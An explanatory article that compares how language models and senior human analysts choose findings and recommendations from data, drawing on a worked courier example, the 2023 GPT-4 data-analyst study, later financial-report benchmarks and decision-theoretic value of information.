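# How language-model data analyses differ from those of senior analysts

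## From a table of figures to an analysis

Data analysis turns recorded figures into a conclusion that someone can use. A company that wants to know why its costs have risen, or which of two suppliers to keep, usually already has the relevant numbers and pays an analyst to work out what follows from them. Since about 2023, people have also asked language models such questions. These are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A model asked about a table will often return a fluent list of figures, such as the highest value, the lowest, the average and a few percentage changes. A senior analyst with the same table tends to report less of it and say more about what to do. Whether this contrast still holds for the models of 2025 and 2026 depends on the part of the analysis, so it helps to distinguish the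 parts first.

### A worked example

A hypothetical shop delivers to two regions, each with its own courier. It has time to review one courier this month, and each return costs it $20.

| Region | Orders | Returns | Return rate | Rate the month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 40 | 10% | no figure |
| South | 6,000 | 480 | 8% | 5% |

The quickest answer is that North has the highest return rate. This is true, but it is a *restatement*, a sentence that repeats values from the data, or simple comparisons of them, without saying what follows. A hurried reader may well mistake it for a reason to review North's courier.

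An analyst would start with the cost. At last month's 5% return rate, South's 6,000 orders would have produced 300 returns instead of 480. The extra 180 cost $3,600 a month. At South's current rate, North would have had 32 returns instead of 40, and the extra 8 cost $160. North's excess could also be chance. With only 400 orders, a gap of two percentage points or more would appear in roughly one month in six even if both regions had the same underlying rate. By the same test, the standard one for a difference between two proportions, a rise as large as South's would happen by chance less than one time in a billion, assuming a similar number of orders the month before. The analyst would therefore recommend reviewing South's courier first, and add that the advice would change if the extra returns turned out to have another cause, such as a new line of shoes that runs small.

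One of the four steps in that answer is choosing the finding. A *finding* is any claim an analysis makes about the data, whether or not it matters to anyone. Even this small table supports many, such as that South takes 94% of the orders and that the overall return rate is 8.1%. Unlike the overall rate, South's rise is *decision-relevant*, meaning that it could change which action is best.

Then comes discounting noise, where *noise* means variation in the figures that chance alone would produce. North's extra 8 returns may be nothing else.

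The analyst also has to give a *method-based justification*, a stated reason for the measure or technique that a reader can check or dispute. Here, the analyst compares dollars rather than rates because the shop pays for each return. A reader could fairly object that the 5% baseline comes from a single month. If South's return rate is normally 7%, its excess shrinks to 60 returns and $1,200. All of North's returns together cost only $800, so no baseline for North can put it ahead, though it may look unfair to measure South against its own past and North against South.

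The last step is the *recommendation*, a specific action with its reason and the conditions under which it would change. This step depends most on information outside the table, which doesn't show why the parcels came back.

The steps differ in how much the analyst has to assume. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) sorts what people can learn from tables into three tiers on this basis. Descriptive knowledge concerns the recorded data and assumes nothing beyond them. Inferential knowledge concerns the process that produced the data, and causal knowledge concerns what would happen if someone intervened. Comparing two averages is descriptive when the question is which is larger, and inferential when the question is whether the difference is more than noise. Someone who asks "Which region has the higher return rate?" may want the inferential answer. Reviewing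 a courier requires causal knowledge, because the shop is assuming that the courier caused the rise in returns and that a review would reduce them, and a return rate can't establish either, however precise it is.

An analyst would do the calculations in a spreadsheet. A language model can write them out as text, but Gomm and colleagues note that its calculations become less reliable as the table grows, so most current tools have the model write and run code instead. A *data agent* is a language model that runs code or queries over several steps to answer a question about data; *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) lists retrieving, joining and summarizing data among its tasks. Because people used the term for very different things, *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) proposed a scale of autonomy from L0 to L5, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. According to *Data Agents* (2026), an L1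 agent answers single prompts, an L2 agent can work with databases and run code, an L3 agent plans and carries out a whole analysis under human supervision, and an L4 agent works without supervision.

This scale measures how much work a person hands over, not how good the agent's judgment is. An L3 agent could choose the sources, join the tables and still report that "North has the highest return rate." An agent that can run any test also may not run the one that is needed. Gomm and colleagues reviewed 58 systems that answer questions from tables and found that those that write Python, which can handle every calculation above, are demonstrated mostly on descriptive questions.

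### Scales for reading and describing data

The distinction between reading values and interpreting them is much older than language models. Its best-known version comes from research on how children read graphs and goes back to Curcio's *Comprehension of Mathematical Relationships Expressed in Graphs* (1987). Monteiro and Ainley's *Interpretation of Graphs* (2003) illustrates Curcio's three levels with a graph of how many raisins students found in their boxes. *Reading the data* means finding a value the graph shows, such as the smallest number of raisins in any box. *Reading between the data* means finding relationships, such as whether all the boxes hold the same number. *Reading beyond the data* means inferring something the graph does not contain, such as how many raisins to expect in another box.

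A later researcher, Shaughnessy, added *reading behind the data*, which means looking for what might have caused the variation and connecting the figures to their context. Weiland, Shelton and Delavari (2024), in *Supporting Teachers' Critical Reading of a Relevant Data Visualization*, extended the scheme and used it to sort what mathematics teachers said about a graphic from North Carolina's education department. They classed 18 of 57 coded remarks as reading behind the data, more than for any other type of reading. One teacher objected that the graphic invited readers to compare an average with a median, and that many people would not know the difference. Stating the method makes this sort of objection possible. The group was tiny and the activity lasted fifteen minutes, so the counts are weak evidence about teachers in general, but the experienced readers in this group did turn quickly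 to where the numbers came from.

For written descriptions of charts, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, built a four-level scale out of 2,147 sentences, most of them by volunteers describing charts in an online survey. The courier case would fill it like this:

| Level | What the sentence conveys | A courier sentence |
|---|---|---|
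| 1 | How the chart is built | The bars show the return rate for each region. |
| 2 | Statistics and comparisons | North has the highest return rate. |
| 3 | Trends and patterns, in everyday words | South's returns have jumped. |
| 4 | Context and explanation from outside the data | South's returns jumped because its courier moved depots. |

Statements about the highest and lowest values, which are common in model-written lists, sit at level 2. People write plenty of these too. Level 2 made up 35% of the volunteers' sentences and level 4 only 13%, even though the researchers had told them to go beyond the chart's basic elements. In an earlier round without that instruction, some people simply repeated the title and axis labels. Listing figures therefore sets models apart from senior analysts much more than from people in general.

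In 2021 Lundgard and Satyanarayan considered that, for the time being, only humans could produce level 4 sentences, apart from a few narrow systems. That view is now out of date. Gomm and colleagues describe DACO, a system trained to turn quantitative findings into recommendations for a particular field, and DAgent, which includes interpretations in its reports. But most of the systems in their review output a result without relating it to anything the reader knows.

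A higher-level sentence on such a scale is not necessarily a better one. The depot sentence in the table may be a pure guess, while "South had 180 more returns than last month's rate would have produced" is only level 2 but settles the shop's decision. The same caution applies to the 0-to-3 complexity scale that researchers used to grade GPT-4 and human analysts in 2023. Readers also don't always move through the levels in order. Monteiro and Ainley asked a student teacher to predict road casualties from a graph that had risen for two years. She noticed the rise but predicted a fall, citing a "gut feeling", press coverage and government safety efforts. They thought her conclusion reasonable, but found answers like hers quite difficult to fit into any hierarchy.

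### Content selection

Researchers who built programs to write text from data had to consider early on how to choose what to include, because they had to tell the programs what to leave out. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) lists this choice first among six traditional tasks, ahead of ordering the material and finding the words. A soccer report need not mention every pass, even if the data contain them all. The choice depends on who will read the text and whether it should inform or persuade them.

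Gkatzia (2016), in *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems*, calls this task *content selection*, the field's other name for it. She gives the example of TREND, a weather system from 1998 that analyzed changes over time in detail but had no way to choose among them. It described every trend it detected, which made its output an early form of the fluent list. In *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018), a neural network with a separate selection step produced text that was more concise and had more relevant facts in it.

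The hard part is deciding what is relevant. Gkatzia points out that experts who summarize the same data pick different events, which makes it awkward to treat any one expert's summary as the right answer. In *Human-like Time Series Summaries via Trend Utility Estimation*, Jandaghi and Pujara (2020) tried to learn the choice from human behavior. They defined a trend's utility as the probability that a person would mention it, and proposed a model that estimates this from features such as how steep or recent the trend is. This is a sensible way to imitate human summaries, but what people mention is not always what would change a decision. For example, many people shown the shop's table would mention that North has the highest rate.

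Gkatzia reports a trial in neonatal intensive care in which doctors and nurses made better decisions from human-written summaries than from computer-written ones. The trial is weak evidence about the effect of content choice, because it did not separate content from wording. The program was also a rule-based system from 2009, so the result is no evidence about current models.

### Why an insight depends on its reader

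People often call the product of good analysis an "insight", but they mean different things by the word. Battle and Ottley (2022), in *What Do We Mean When We Say "Insight"?*, reviewed 42 papers on data visualization and found researchers using it for anything a person says about the data, for statistical facts, for hypotheses and the evidence behind them, and for links between a result and what someone already knows. Their synthesis keeps the last of these. For example, crime records can show whether reported crime in a city is rising or falling, but readers have to draw on their own knowledge to explain why.

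Gomm and colleagues adapt this into the definition that fits best here. An insight links analytical knowledge, the direct output of computation on data, with a person's existing understanding, including their expertise, their organization and their past experience. This link makes the finding something the reader can use.

Suppose two people at the shop read "South's return rate rose from 5% to 8% this month." The operations manager knows that South switched to a cheaper courier on the first of the month. For her the sentence is an insight, because she can compare the $3,600 in extra returns with what the new contract saves. A new colleague who doesn't know about the switch can't tell what the increase means for the shop, so for him the sentence only restates the figures. A writer who knows about the switch can fix this by adding half a line about it, but a model that has only the table lacks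 that information.

Curcio's results support the same conclusion, though only for the younger students. Among the 204 fourth graders in the study, but not the 185 seventh graders, prior knowledge of a graph's topic helped predict how well students understood the graph, even after accounting for their reading and mathematics scores. *Making Sense of Graphs* (Friel, Curcio and Bright, 2001) later listed the reader's characteristics among four factors that appear to affect comprehension.

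Answering questions well is hard for a system because it sees only the request, which leaves the reader's need partly hidden. Gomm and colleagues separate the *validity* of an analysis, the yes-or-no matter of whether it uses suitable data and operations to address the need, from its *utility*, which is how well it serves the person. The best analysis is the valid one with the highest utility among those the available tables support. In their example, a health officer asks for average nitrogen dioxide by borough in order to plan traffic policy. The averages may be correct and still mislead her, because they reflect where the sensors are rather than where people breathe the air.

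Not every reader wants interpretation. When Lundgard and Satyanarayan had 90 sighted and 30 blind readers rank chart descriptions, the sighted readers found levels 3 and 4 most useful. The blind readers preferred levels 2 and 3, and 63% of them were emphatic that a description should leave out the writer's own interpretation. One wanted time to interpret the numbers before reading anyone's analysis. Judging descriptions of charts they could not see is different from asking for advice, but a clean list of figures may be the right answer for someone who plans to do the analysis themselves.

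Analyses are hard to grade because what a good one should include depends partly on its reader. Evaluators often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for scoring an open-ended answer. A rubric for the courier question might give two points for choosing South, one for noticing that North's excess could be due to chance and one for stating what would change the advice. To save human effort, evaluators may use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models, as several of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in the review by Gomm and colleagues do. With either tool, somebody has to decide in advance what the reader knows. An answer written for the operations manager could lose points for leaving out the change of courier, even though she arranged it herself.

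## Models and human analysts on the same questions

*Is GPT-4 a Good Data Analyst?* (Cheng, Li and Bing, 2023) shows more clearly than any other study how a model's analysis can differ from a senior analyst's. Cheng, Li and Bing gave the same questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and to five analysts they had hired. The two seniors each had more than five years' experience, one in finance and one in the internet industry. The two juniors had about two years or less, and the fifth was an intern at a consulting firm. GPT-4's scores don't indicate how well 2026 models perform, but comparing its answers with the seniors' is still useful because it shows where in an analysis they differed.

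### The 2023 procedure

GPT-4 first received a question and the database's schema, which lists the tables and columns but holds none of the data. It then wrote code to select the relevant figures and draw a chart. Cheng and colleagues ran the code offline to keep the raw data private, and this produced the chart and a text file of its values. Finally, GPT-4 received the question and the text file, with the instruction "Generate analysis and insights about the data in 5 bullet points."

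This procedure shaped the answers. GPT-4 had to choose its columns before it saw any data, and it couldn't go back for more when a result looked odd, as data agents now can. It also couldn't run code in the last step, so it did any further arithmetic in text, and in one example it got the average height and weight of nine people wrong. It had only the database to work from, except in a small side test that added web search results. GPT-4 was also instructed to give five points about the data, with no mention of a decision, so a list of five observations was a fair response.

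The main test used 1,000 questions chosen at random from NvBench, a public collection for testing programs that turn plain-language requests into charts. One was a request for a scatter chart showing the correlation between height and weight. Two of six professional graders marked each answer. They found 94% of GPT-4's sentences correct and all of them relevant to the question, and gave it full marks for fluency. Its charts scored lower on correctness, 0.78 out of 1, mostly because of small errors.

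The hired analysts answered 100 of the questions between them.

| Analysts | Questions | Correctness: analysts | Correctness: GPT-4 | Complexity: analysts | Complexity: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 30 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 2.01 | 2.18 |
| Junior | 30 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.98 | 2.32 |
| Intern | 40 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.59 | 2.28 |

Correctness is the share of bullet points with no false information, and complexity is an average on a scale from 0 to 3. Each group had its own questions, so it makes sense to compare an analyst with GPT-4 in the same row but not the seniors with the juniors.

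The senior analysts got about one bullet point in fifty wrong, and GPT-4 got more than one in six wrong. This probably overstates GPT-4's usual error rate, since it scored 0.94 on the full thousand questions. GPT-4 took about 100 seconds and cost about 5 cents per question, while a senior analyst took 13 minutes and cost $11.

Models have become much more accurate since then. Plotly, a software company, reports in *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* that no model earned an A on its analytics exam until July 2026, and that by November four models passed all 43 items. Passing a fixed exam takes a different skill from deciding what to report, but a current model is unlikely to lose to a senior analyst for the reason GPT-4 did on those thirty questions.

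### What the complexity score rewards

GPT-4 scored higher on complexity than every group, including the senior analysts, but this may not mean its analysis was deeper, because the top mark depended partly on wording. A bullet point got 0 if it only described the chart's axes, 1 if it repeated a visible value, such as Wednesday's figure of 50, 2 if it made a comparison or calculation, such as "Wednesday has the highest score, reaching 50", and 3 if it contained an insight. The guidelines' example of an insight reports the same 50 and continues with "indicating" or "suggesting". Cheng and colleagues told the graders that words like these are basically worth 3 points, provided that the insight is about the content of the figure.

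A sentence can meet this standard just by being phrased as an insight. In an answer about students, GPT-4 wrote that an average grade of 3.15 "indicates a relatively good performance on tests". In the terms used here, this is a restatement, because it tells a reader who knows the grading scale nothing new. In another answer, which Cheng and colleagues present as a good case, GPT-4 wrote that two helicopter models accounted for 50% of the wins in a competition, "indicating their dominance in the competition". By its own counts, they had four of the seven wins, or 57%, and two wins each is weak evidence of dominance.

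The seniors' most useful sentences often lack words like "indicate" or "suggest". For example, "Hence, we would recommend Rose Wine Creek Ranch" contains neither, and the scale has no level for a recommendation. In another case, a senior looked at rugby players' average points by position and called the result "a bit surprising", because wingers are usually the star scorers. The senior then suggested rethinking the players' positions, but only "if there's no data issue". The result might not surprise a rugby fan, since the two top-scoring positions often take the kicks at goal. Still, the senior was comparing the figures with outside knowledge and telling the reader to check them before acting. Cheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to make its suggestions confidently and without stating assumptions. They also suspected that the analysts' use of background knowledge had lowered their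 relevance scores.

It is unclear how much the wording rule inflated GPT-4's average. But GPT-4 led the senior analysts by only 0.17 points, which on this scale is weak evidence that its analyses were more insightful.

A stricter measure gives a less favorable result, even for a newer model. *AnalysisBank* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counted a claim as an insight only if it went beyond what a careful reading of the source would yield, such as inferring that a company had gained market share because its revenue fell less steeply than a competitor's. When GPT-5.1 wrote financial reports from a plain prompt, 9.8% of its claims about market data and 15.7% of its claims about earnings calls met this standard. Another 45% and 30%, respectively, were standard expert analysis, such as splitting a fall in revenue into volume and price. About half of its claims were neither. An LLM judge classified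 the claims, and Yang and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Their main results give no insight rate for the experts' own reports, however, so it isn't clear whether experts would score higher than GPT-5.1.

### Five open questions

The NvBench questions usually name the measure and the type of chart, which leaves an analyst little to decide. Cheng and colleagues wrote five broader questions after analysts told them that these were too specific, and a few senior analysts accepted the new ones as realistic. One senior analyst, one junior analyst and GPT-4 answered them. Cheng and colleagues themselves ranked the answers, giving 3 points to the best and 1 to the worst.

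| Question | Senior | GPT-4 | Junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which candidate to accept | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Which students do well on tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| How to cut staff costs by moving employees between regions | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Which hotel room is the most popular | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Which wines to recommend to a client | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 5 |

The first question was "Which candidate should we accept?", with a database of poll results. GPT-4 ranked six candidates by average support and favored Vincent Montméat, who had 33%. It added that some of the others might be worth considering if "additional factors" mattered, but didn't name any. The database also recorded how many people opposed each candidate, which was an obvious factor to consider. GPT-4 may not have seen those figures when it wrote its analysis, because it received only what its own code had extracted.

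The senior analyst subtracted opposition from support to get a "net polarity rate", which led the analyst to choose Loïc De Kergret instead of Montméat. Montméat had more support but also much more opposition, and the analyst justified this method by explaining that a candidate needs to do well on both.

The junior also noticed that one candidate had both the highest support and the highest opposition, but reported these in two separate bullet points and said nothing more about them.

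The senior's answer also has weaknesses. Subtracting opposition from support assumes that each opponent cancels out one supporter. That may suit a group that wants a candidate few people would resent, but it is the wrong measure for an election won by whoever gets the most votes. The net rate also ignores people the polls counted as unsure or willing to consider a candidate. Every candidate had more opposition than support, so "none of these" may have deserved a mention. The senior placed De Kergret second on support, while GPT-4's figures put Hubert Henno just ahead of him, at 0.25 to 0.24. Either the senior or GPT-4 made a mistake, or they averaged the polls differently. Readers can raise most of these objections only because the senior stated the measure.

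The wine question was about a client who had a $60 budget and disliked Zinfandel. GPT-4 did not recommend a specific wine. It reported that prices ranged from $9 to $60, that none of the listed wines was a Zinfandel, and that Sauvignon Blanc, Pinot Noir and Chardonnay appeared most often, from which it inferred that they were popular.

The senior divided each wine's score by its price, set a minimum score of 90, and recommended a rosé called Rose Wine Creek Ranch, which scored 90 and cost $15. The answer is clear, but the measure is debatable because prices vary so much more than scores that it will nearly always pick one of the cheapest wines that meet the minimum. The rosé earns 6 points per dollar, so if scores stop at 100, a wine would have to cost less than $16.67 to beat it. Without the minimum, a $9 wine would beat the rosé with any score above 54. The choice therefore depends heavily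 on the 90-point cutoff, and the senior gave no reason for it.

It also isn't clear from the question that the client wanted value for money. Someone with $60 to spend on one special bottle might prefer Papas Block, which the junior recommended because it had the highest score within the budget. If the $60 had to cover a dinner party, four bottles of the rosé would be a better answer. A senior analyst in a real job could have asked the client what the wine was for.

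Cheng and colleagues nevertheless ranked the junior last on this question because of an unclear chart and some irrelevant bullet points, such as one saying that all the wines came from California. Those are fair criticisms of the presentation, but the junior recommended a wine that met the client's conditions, while GPT-4 recommended none. Anyone who cared mainly about the decision would probably swap their rankings, which would reduce GPT-4's total to 11.

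GPT-4's win on the staffing question is just as open to dispute. Cheng and colleagues liked that three of its bullet points mentioned possible cost reductions. However, one of its ideas was to move people from the Americas to Europe, where the company had only two employees, to staff departments that Europe didn't have. It didn't explain how this would save money, and none of its points mentioned pay. The senior analyst suggested moving the one European human resources job to the United States, keeping the public relations job in Europe if the company's marketing focused there, and checking labor costs in each place. This is closer to a recommendation because it names an action and a condition. Only the junior analyst, who again came last, looked at salaries.

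All three gave the same answer to the question about students, but GPT-4's bullet points show how its procedure could produce a misleading analysis. Its code extracted only the top three students, and GPT-4 then described the third-best as having "the lowest score among the three students", although the junior analyst counted eight in the database.

The rankings can't show that a senior analyst is better than GPT-4 or that the two are equal. If the senior and GPT-4 had swapped ranks on any one of the senior's three wins, GPT-4 would have finished ahead by 13 to 12. The researchers did the ranking themselves, apparently without hiding who wrote each answer, and one senior can't represent the profession. They also didn't ask GPT-4 for a recommendation with reasons, so the study can't show whether it could have given one. Cheng and colleagues called GPT-4's performance comparable to a senior's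 and said more research was needed before concluding that it could replace analysts.

The text of the answers is better evidence than the points. The senior analyst discussed which measure to use in four of the five answers, and GPT-4 did so in none. Five questions is a small sample, but this difference is more specific than a total of 13 points against 12, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ranking.

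### Financial summaries in 2025

A later paper, *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (Koraag, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), used a task from the finance department of Getinge, a Swedish medical technology company. Getinge's business controllers, who track the company's results and explain them to others, write short comments on why orders and sales have changed. The researchers built two systems to draft these comments. One used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other gave the task in four prompts to a small open model running on an ordinary computer. Each system wrote 20 summaries, and two controllers spent a week comparing them with the human versions.

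The controllers liked GPT-4o's concise, professional language and thought that both systems produced helpful first drafts. But the drafts included product lines that the controllers would have left out because the changes were too small to matter. The controllers also found that GPT-4o sometimes omitted key drivers or prioritized the wrong changes, and they complained that the summaries contained no figures.

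GPT-4o's summaries were criticized for giving too much detail and too few figures, but the prompt ruled out numbers, speculation and recommendations, and set a limit of four sentences. The human-written examples that Koraag and colleagues print contain no figures either. The missing figures therefore don't show what GPT-4o would do without those instructions. The prompt also explains part of another complaint, that GPT-4o confused readers by naming a main cause of growth and a main cause of decline in the same summary, because it included an instruction to look for both.

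The criticism of GPT-4o's priorities is better supported. In one pair of summaries, the human writer reported that the Isolation product line was down in every region. GPT-4o's summary didn't mention Isolation, although its prompt included a request for product lines that moved in the same direction everywhere. It did include a decline in Bio Reactors in China and the Asia-Pacific region, which the human writer had left out.

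Koraag and colleagues later split GPT-4o's task into an analysis step and a writing step. The analysis generally matched the data, but the summary sometimes omitted or contradicted what the analysis had found. This suggests GPT-4o could often find the right trends and then lose them while choosing what to write. However, two readers at one company, working with altered data, can't establish how common the problem is.

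Better models than GPT-4o were also available by then. GPT-4o came last in a test of six models published by the CFA Institute (2025), a professional body for investment analysts. The models wrote SWOT analyses, which set out a company's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Those that spent 10 to 15 minutes on research and reasoning gave more context and made fewer generic statements.

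### Comparisons from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the 2023 test of open questions with current models and senior analysts. Several are similar enough to be useful, but they differ in their questions and in who judges the answers.

When a question has one answer that events will confirm, a model can do very well against professionals. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared quarterly earnings estimates from Samaya's system with Wall Street's, and the system won 40 times out of 50. That result would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. But the measure was already fixed, so nobody had to decide what was worth asking.

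In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing models and analysts on an open question. They collected 100 research reports on 25 large US companies, written by professional analysts at two firms, and had four AI agents write reports on the same companies for matching dates, following each firm's usual structure. The agents could search the web and plan their own research. GPT-5 graded every report from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), after a trial in which it agreed with human experts on 80% of the comparisons.

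Professionals at both firms outscored the best agent, Google's Gemini. Firm A's reports averaged 2.84 to Gemini's 2.31, and Firm B's averaged 1.96 to Gemini's 1.78. On analytical depth, which covers causes, uncertainty and what investors should do, Firm A led 3.73 to 3.00, but Firm B led only 2.28 to 2.24. The gap between the two firms was larger than the gap between either firm and Gemini, so whether an agent matches professional analysts depends a lot on which analysts it is compared with. Gemini's reports in Firm A's format even outscored those of Firm B's professionals, who wrote about the same companies.

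Haque and colleagues described most of the agents' reports as "more descriptive rather than analytical". For Apple, a professional forecast how many iPhones the company would sell and the revenue from them, while the agents used a generic template of company-wide totals. One professional report valued a company at $175 a share if regulators damaged its search business and at $266 if it kept its dominance, so readers would know which events should change their minds. An agent's report gave a single target price of $210.

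The agents matched or beat the analysts in some respects. Gemini scored slightly higher than both firms for stating and justifying its assumptions, which is surprising because GPT-4 gave little detail about its measures in 2023. OpenAI's agent correctly predicted whether a share price would rise or fall over six months in 77% of its buy and sell recommendations, compared with 53% for Firm A. But Firm B got 83% right, more than any agent that followed its format.

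The stock predictions call for some caution because the agents wrote their reports after the professionals had published theirs, and sometimes after the companies had announced their earnings. Haque and colleagues told the agents to use only sources available when the professional report came out and checked their citations, but citations don't show everything an agent has read. Current agents would probably do better in the general comparison, since all four agents tested ran on models from 2025.

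The choice of judge also matters. Yang and colleagues had an LLM judge compare GPT-5.1's reports with those of human experts, first as an analyst and then as an investor. The judge preferred GPT-5.1 or called a tie in 71% of trials on market data and in every trial on earnings calls, yet only 10% to 16% of the claims in GPT-5.1's reports were insights. Either the experts' reports also contained few insights, or the judge's preference was based on something else.

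*DSArena* (2026), which compares models with each other, gives some reason to doubt LLM judges. People reading analyses of their own problems tended to want the key findings quickly, with clear charts and tables. LLM judges gave more weight to validation checks, confidence intervals and stated limitations. A model could score well with such a judge by writing a careful report that its intended reader would find hard to use.

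Human judges have also favored recent models in some blind tests. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) built tasks for 44 occupations from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the relevant field ranks two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a person. In updated results, the top model won or tied about 74% of the time. This is strong evidence that models can produce professional work when the task specifies what to deliver. However, most of the 44 occupations have little to do with data analysis, and a defined task leaves less room for the choice that separated the senior analyst from GPT-4 on the candidate question.

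A study by researchers at Oxford and Stanford may have tested that choice more directly, but only a secondhand account is available. According to PulseAugur's *AI agents outperform human writers in spreadsheet analysis*, which summarizes social media posts about the study, seven agents received raw spreadsheets and competed with human data journalists in a blind test. The agents won overall but only tied with long, professionally designed articles. One post attributed the remaining human advantage to angle, design and presentation. An article's angle is the finding the writer builds it around, so the agents would again be weaker at choosing what to emphasize, although a journalist's readers usually have no particular decision to make.

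Many analysts now use these tools themselves. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data science competition in which 29 teams worked with AI on problems from particular fields. AI systems working alone finished below the top quarter of participants, though they may still have beaten more than half. The strongest entries came from people and AI working together.

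## Choosing the finding that matters for the decision

GPT-4o's summary for Getinge left out the Isolation product line and included Bio Reactors, although both had declined. To call one of them the better choice, a critic needs a way to rank true findings against each other. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a measure for this called the *value of information*:

> Value of a finding = expected payoff of the best action after learning the finding − expected payoff of the best action without it

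An expected payoff is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

### What a finding is worth

Suppose a company can launch a product or drop it. A launch is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 60, and dropping the product gains 0. Launching is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 on average, so a company that knows nothing more should launch. Now suppose an analyst can find out in advance whether the launch would succeed. Half the time it would, so the company launches and gains 100; otherwise it drops the product and gains 0. That averages 50, so the finding is worth 50 − 20 = 30.

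A finding that leaves the best action unchanged doesn't help with the decision, however striking it is. For example, if a company would launch a product wherever its early sign-ups came from, learning that nine in ten came from one small town doesn't help it decide whether to launch.

Most findings are less certain than the one in this example. A survey that is right 80% of the time is worth 14. After a bad result, the chance of success falls to 20% and a launch would lose 28 on average, so the company drops the product. But a survey that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a bad result the chance of success is 40%, a launch is still worth 4, and the company launches anyway. Two such surveys, if independent, are worth 2.8 together, because two bad results lower the chance of success to 31%, below the 37.5% at which a launch breaks even. An analyst who ranks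 findings one at a time can therefore miss some that matter only in combination.

The formula values a finding before anyone knows the result. An analyst writing a report already knows the result, and can ask how much better off the reader will be than if they had acted without it. The company was planning to launch, so learning that the launch will succeed gains it nothing, while learning that it will fail saves it 60. (The average of 0 and 60 is again 30.) A report should therefore lead with the findings that change the reader's plan, although it may be worth including a line about one that confirms the plan so that the reader can stop checking.

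Suppose the owner of the shop with two couriers plans to review North's courier because of its 10% return rate, and that a review would remove a courier's excess returns. Reviewing South's courier instead would save $3,600 a month rather than $160, so the finding about South's rise is worth $3,440 a month to this owner, but nothing to an owner who had already chosen South.

Analysts can rarely put a probability and a payoff on every finding, and the formula leaves out the time it takes to read one. Its result also depends on which decision the analyst has in mind, since a figure that is useless for this month's review might matter when the courier's contract comes up for renewal. The analyst can still use a rough version by finding out what the reader plans to do, then looking for findings that could change that plan.

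An easier way to rank findings is by surprise. *Taxi* (2026) describes a system that analyzes records of AI agents at work and orders its findings by how much they would surprise a competent reviewer. It treats simple tallies of outcomes as background unless the rate is surprising. Ranking this way should keep many restatements out of first place, and it doesn't require knowing what the reader will decide. But equally surprising findings can differ in value. In the launch example, success and failure are equally surprising because each had a 50% chance, yet only news of failure changes what the company does.

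### Summaries that lead to the same decision

Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, applied a related idea to text. They pointed out that an ordinary summary of a patient's medical notes might mention a knee injury, which doesn't help a doctor assess the risk of pancreatic cancer. They proposed that a summary meant to support a decision should lead to the same decision as the full text.

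To test this, they trained a model to read a restaurant's first ten Yelp reviews and predict its average rating after 50. Their method then picked sentences that led the model to nearly the same prediction as all ten reviews did. It also favored sentences that covered the range of opinions without repeating each other. For one restaurant, an ordinary summarizer picked only positive sentences. The decision-focused summary included a complaint, which helped readers comparing two restaurants see that this one would end up with the lower rating.

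The summaries reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the method used that same model to choose the sentences. The test with people is more informative. Hsu and Tan showed participants summaries of two restaurants with equal early ratings and asked which would be rated higher later. Participants were right 54.7% of the time with decision-focused summaries, but did no better than chance (49% to 51%) with the three other kinds. The model chose correctly for 85.5% of the same pairs using the decision-focused summaries, so the sentences contained much more useful information than people used.

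This standard can detect when a summary has lost something the decision needed, but not whether the decision was good, because a summary that faithfully reproduces a bad decision gets a perfect score.

People who summarize an analysis also write about more than what matters for a decision. In *Empirical Insights into Analytic Provenance Summarization* (Esmaeili, Suarez and colleagues, 2024), students reviewed recordings of other people analyzing fictional intelligence documents for about 90 minutes and wrote a series of index cards, each summarizing one stage of the work. In the 18 sets of cards that the researchers kept, about half of the important terms referred to the data, only about 6% were findings, and another 6% were what the researchers called insights, or a deeper understanding of the findings.

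As the work went on, findings and insights took up more of the cards, while descriptions of the analyst's actions and indirect references to the data became less common. Names and other specific details from the data tended to be most common in the middle. Part of this shift is inevitable, since an analyst has few findings to report at the start. Students summarizing a stranger's work also may not write as a senior analyst would. Still, a bulleted list of values looks more like an early card than a late one.

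### InsightBench and its score

A benchmark that tests how well a model selects findings needs a list of the ones worth finding. *InsightBench* (Sahu, Puri and colleagues, 2024) created such a list by planting patterns in 100 business datasets of 500 rows each, modeled on those of the software company ServiceNow. In one dataset, for example, the time needed to resolve an incident grows steadily over the year. The benchmark has 475 *reference insights*, which are the listed findings that a model ought to report, or fewer than five per dataset on average.

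Sahu and colleagues also built a data agent, AgentPoirot, which receives a dataset and a goal such as finding imbalances in how incidents are distributed across categories. It generates three broad questions and four follow-ups to each, writes code to answer them, and reports 15 findings and a summary. An LLM judge then rates how well the findings match the reference insights.

If *A* is the set of the model's findings and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the reference insights, the score is

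> score(*A*) = [max *M*(*g*₁, *a*) + max *M*(*g*₂, *a*) + … + max *M*(*g*ₙ, *a*)] ÷ *n*

Here *M*(*g*, *a*) is the judge's rating of how well finding *a* matches reference insight *g*, and each maximum is the best rating that any finding in *A* achieves. In words, the score is the average, over the reference insights, of the best match among the model's findings. (The formula printed in the paper has "argmax", which would pick out the finding rather than its rating, but the accompanying text describes this average.)

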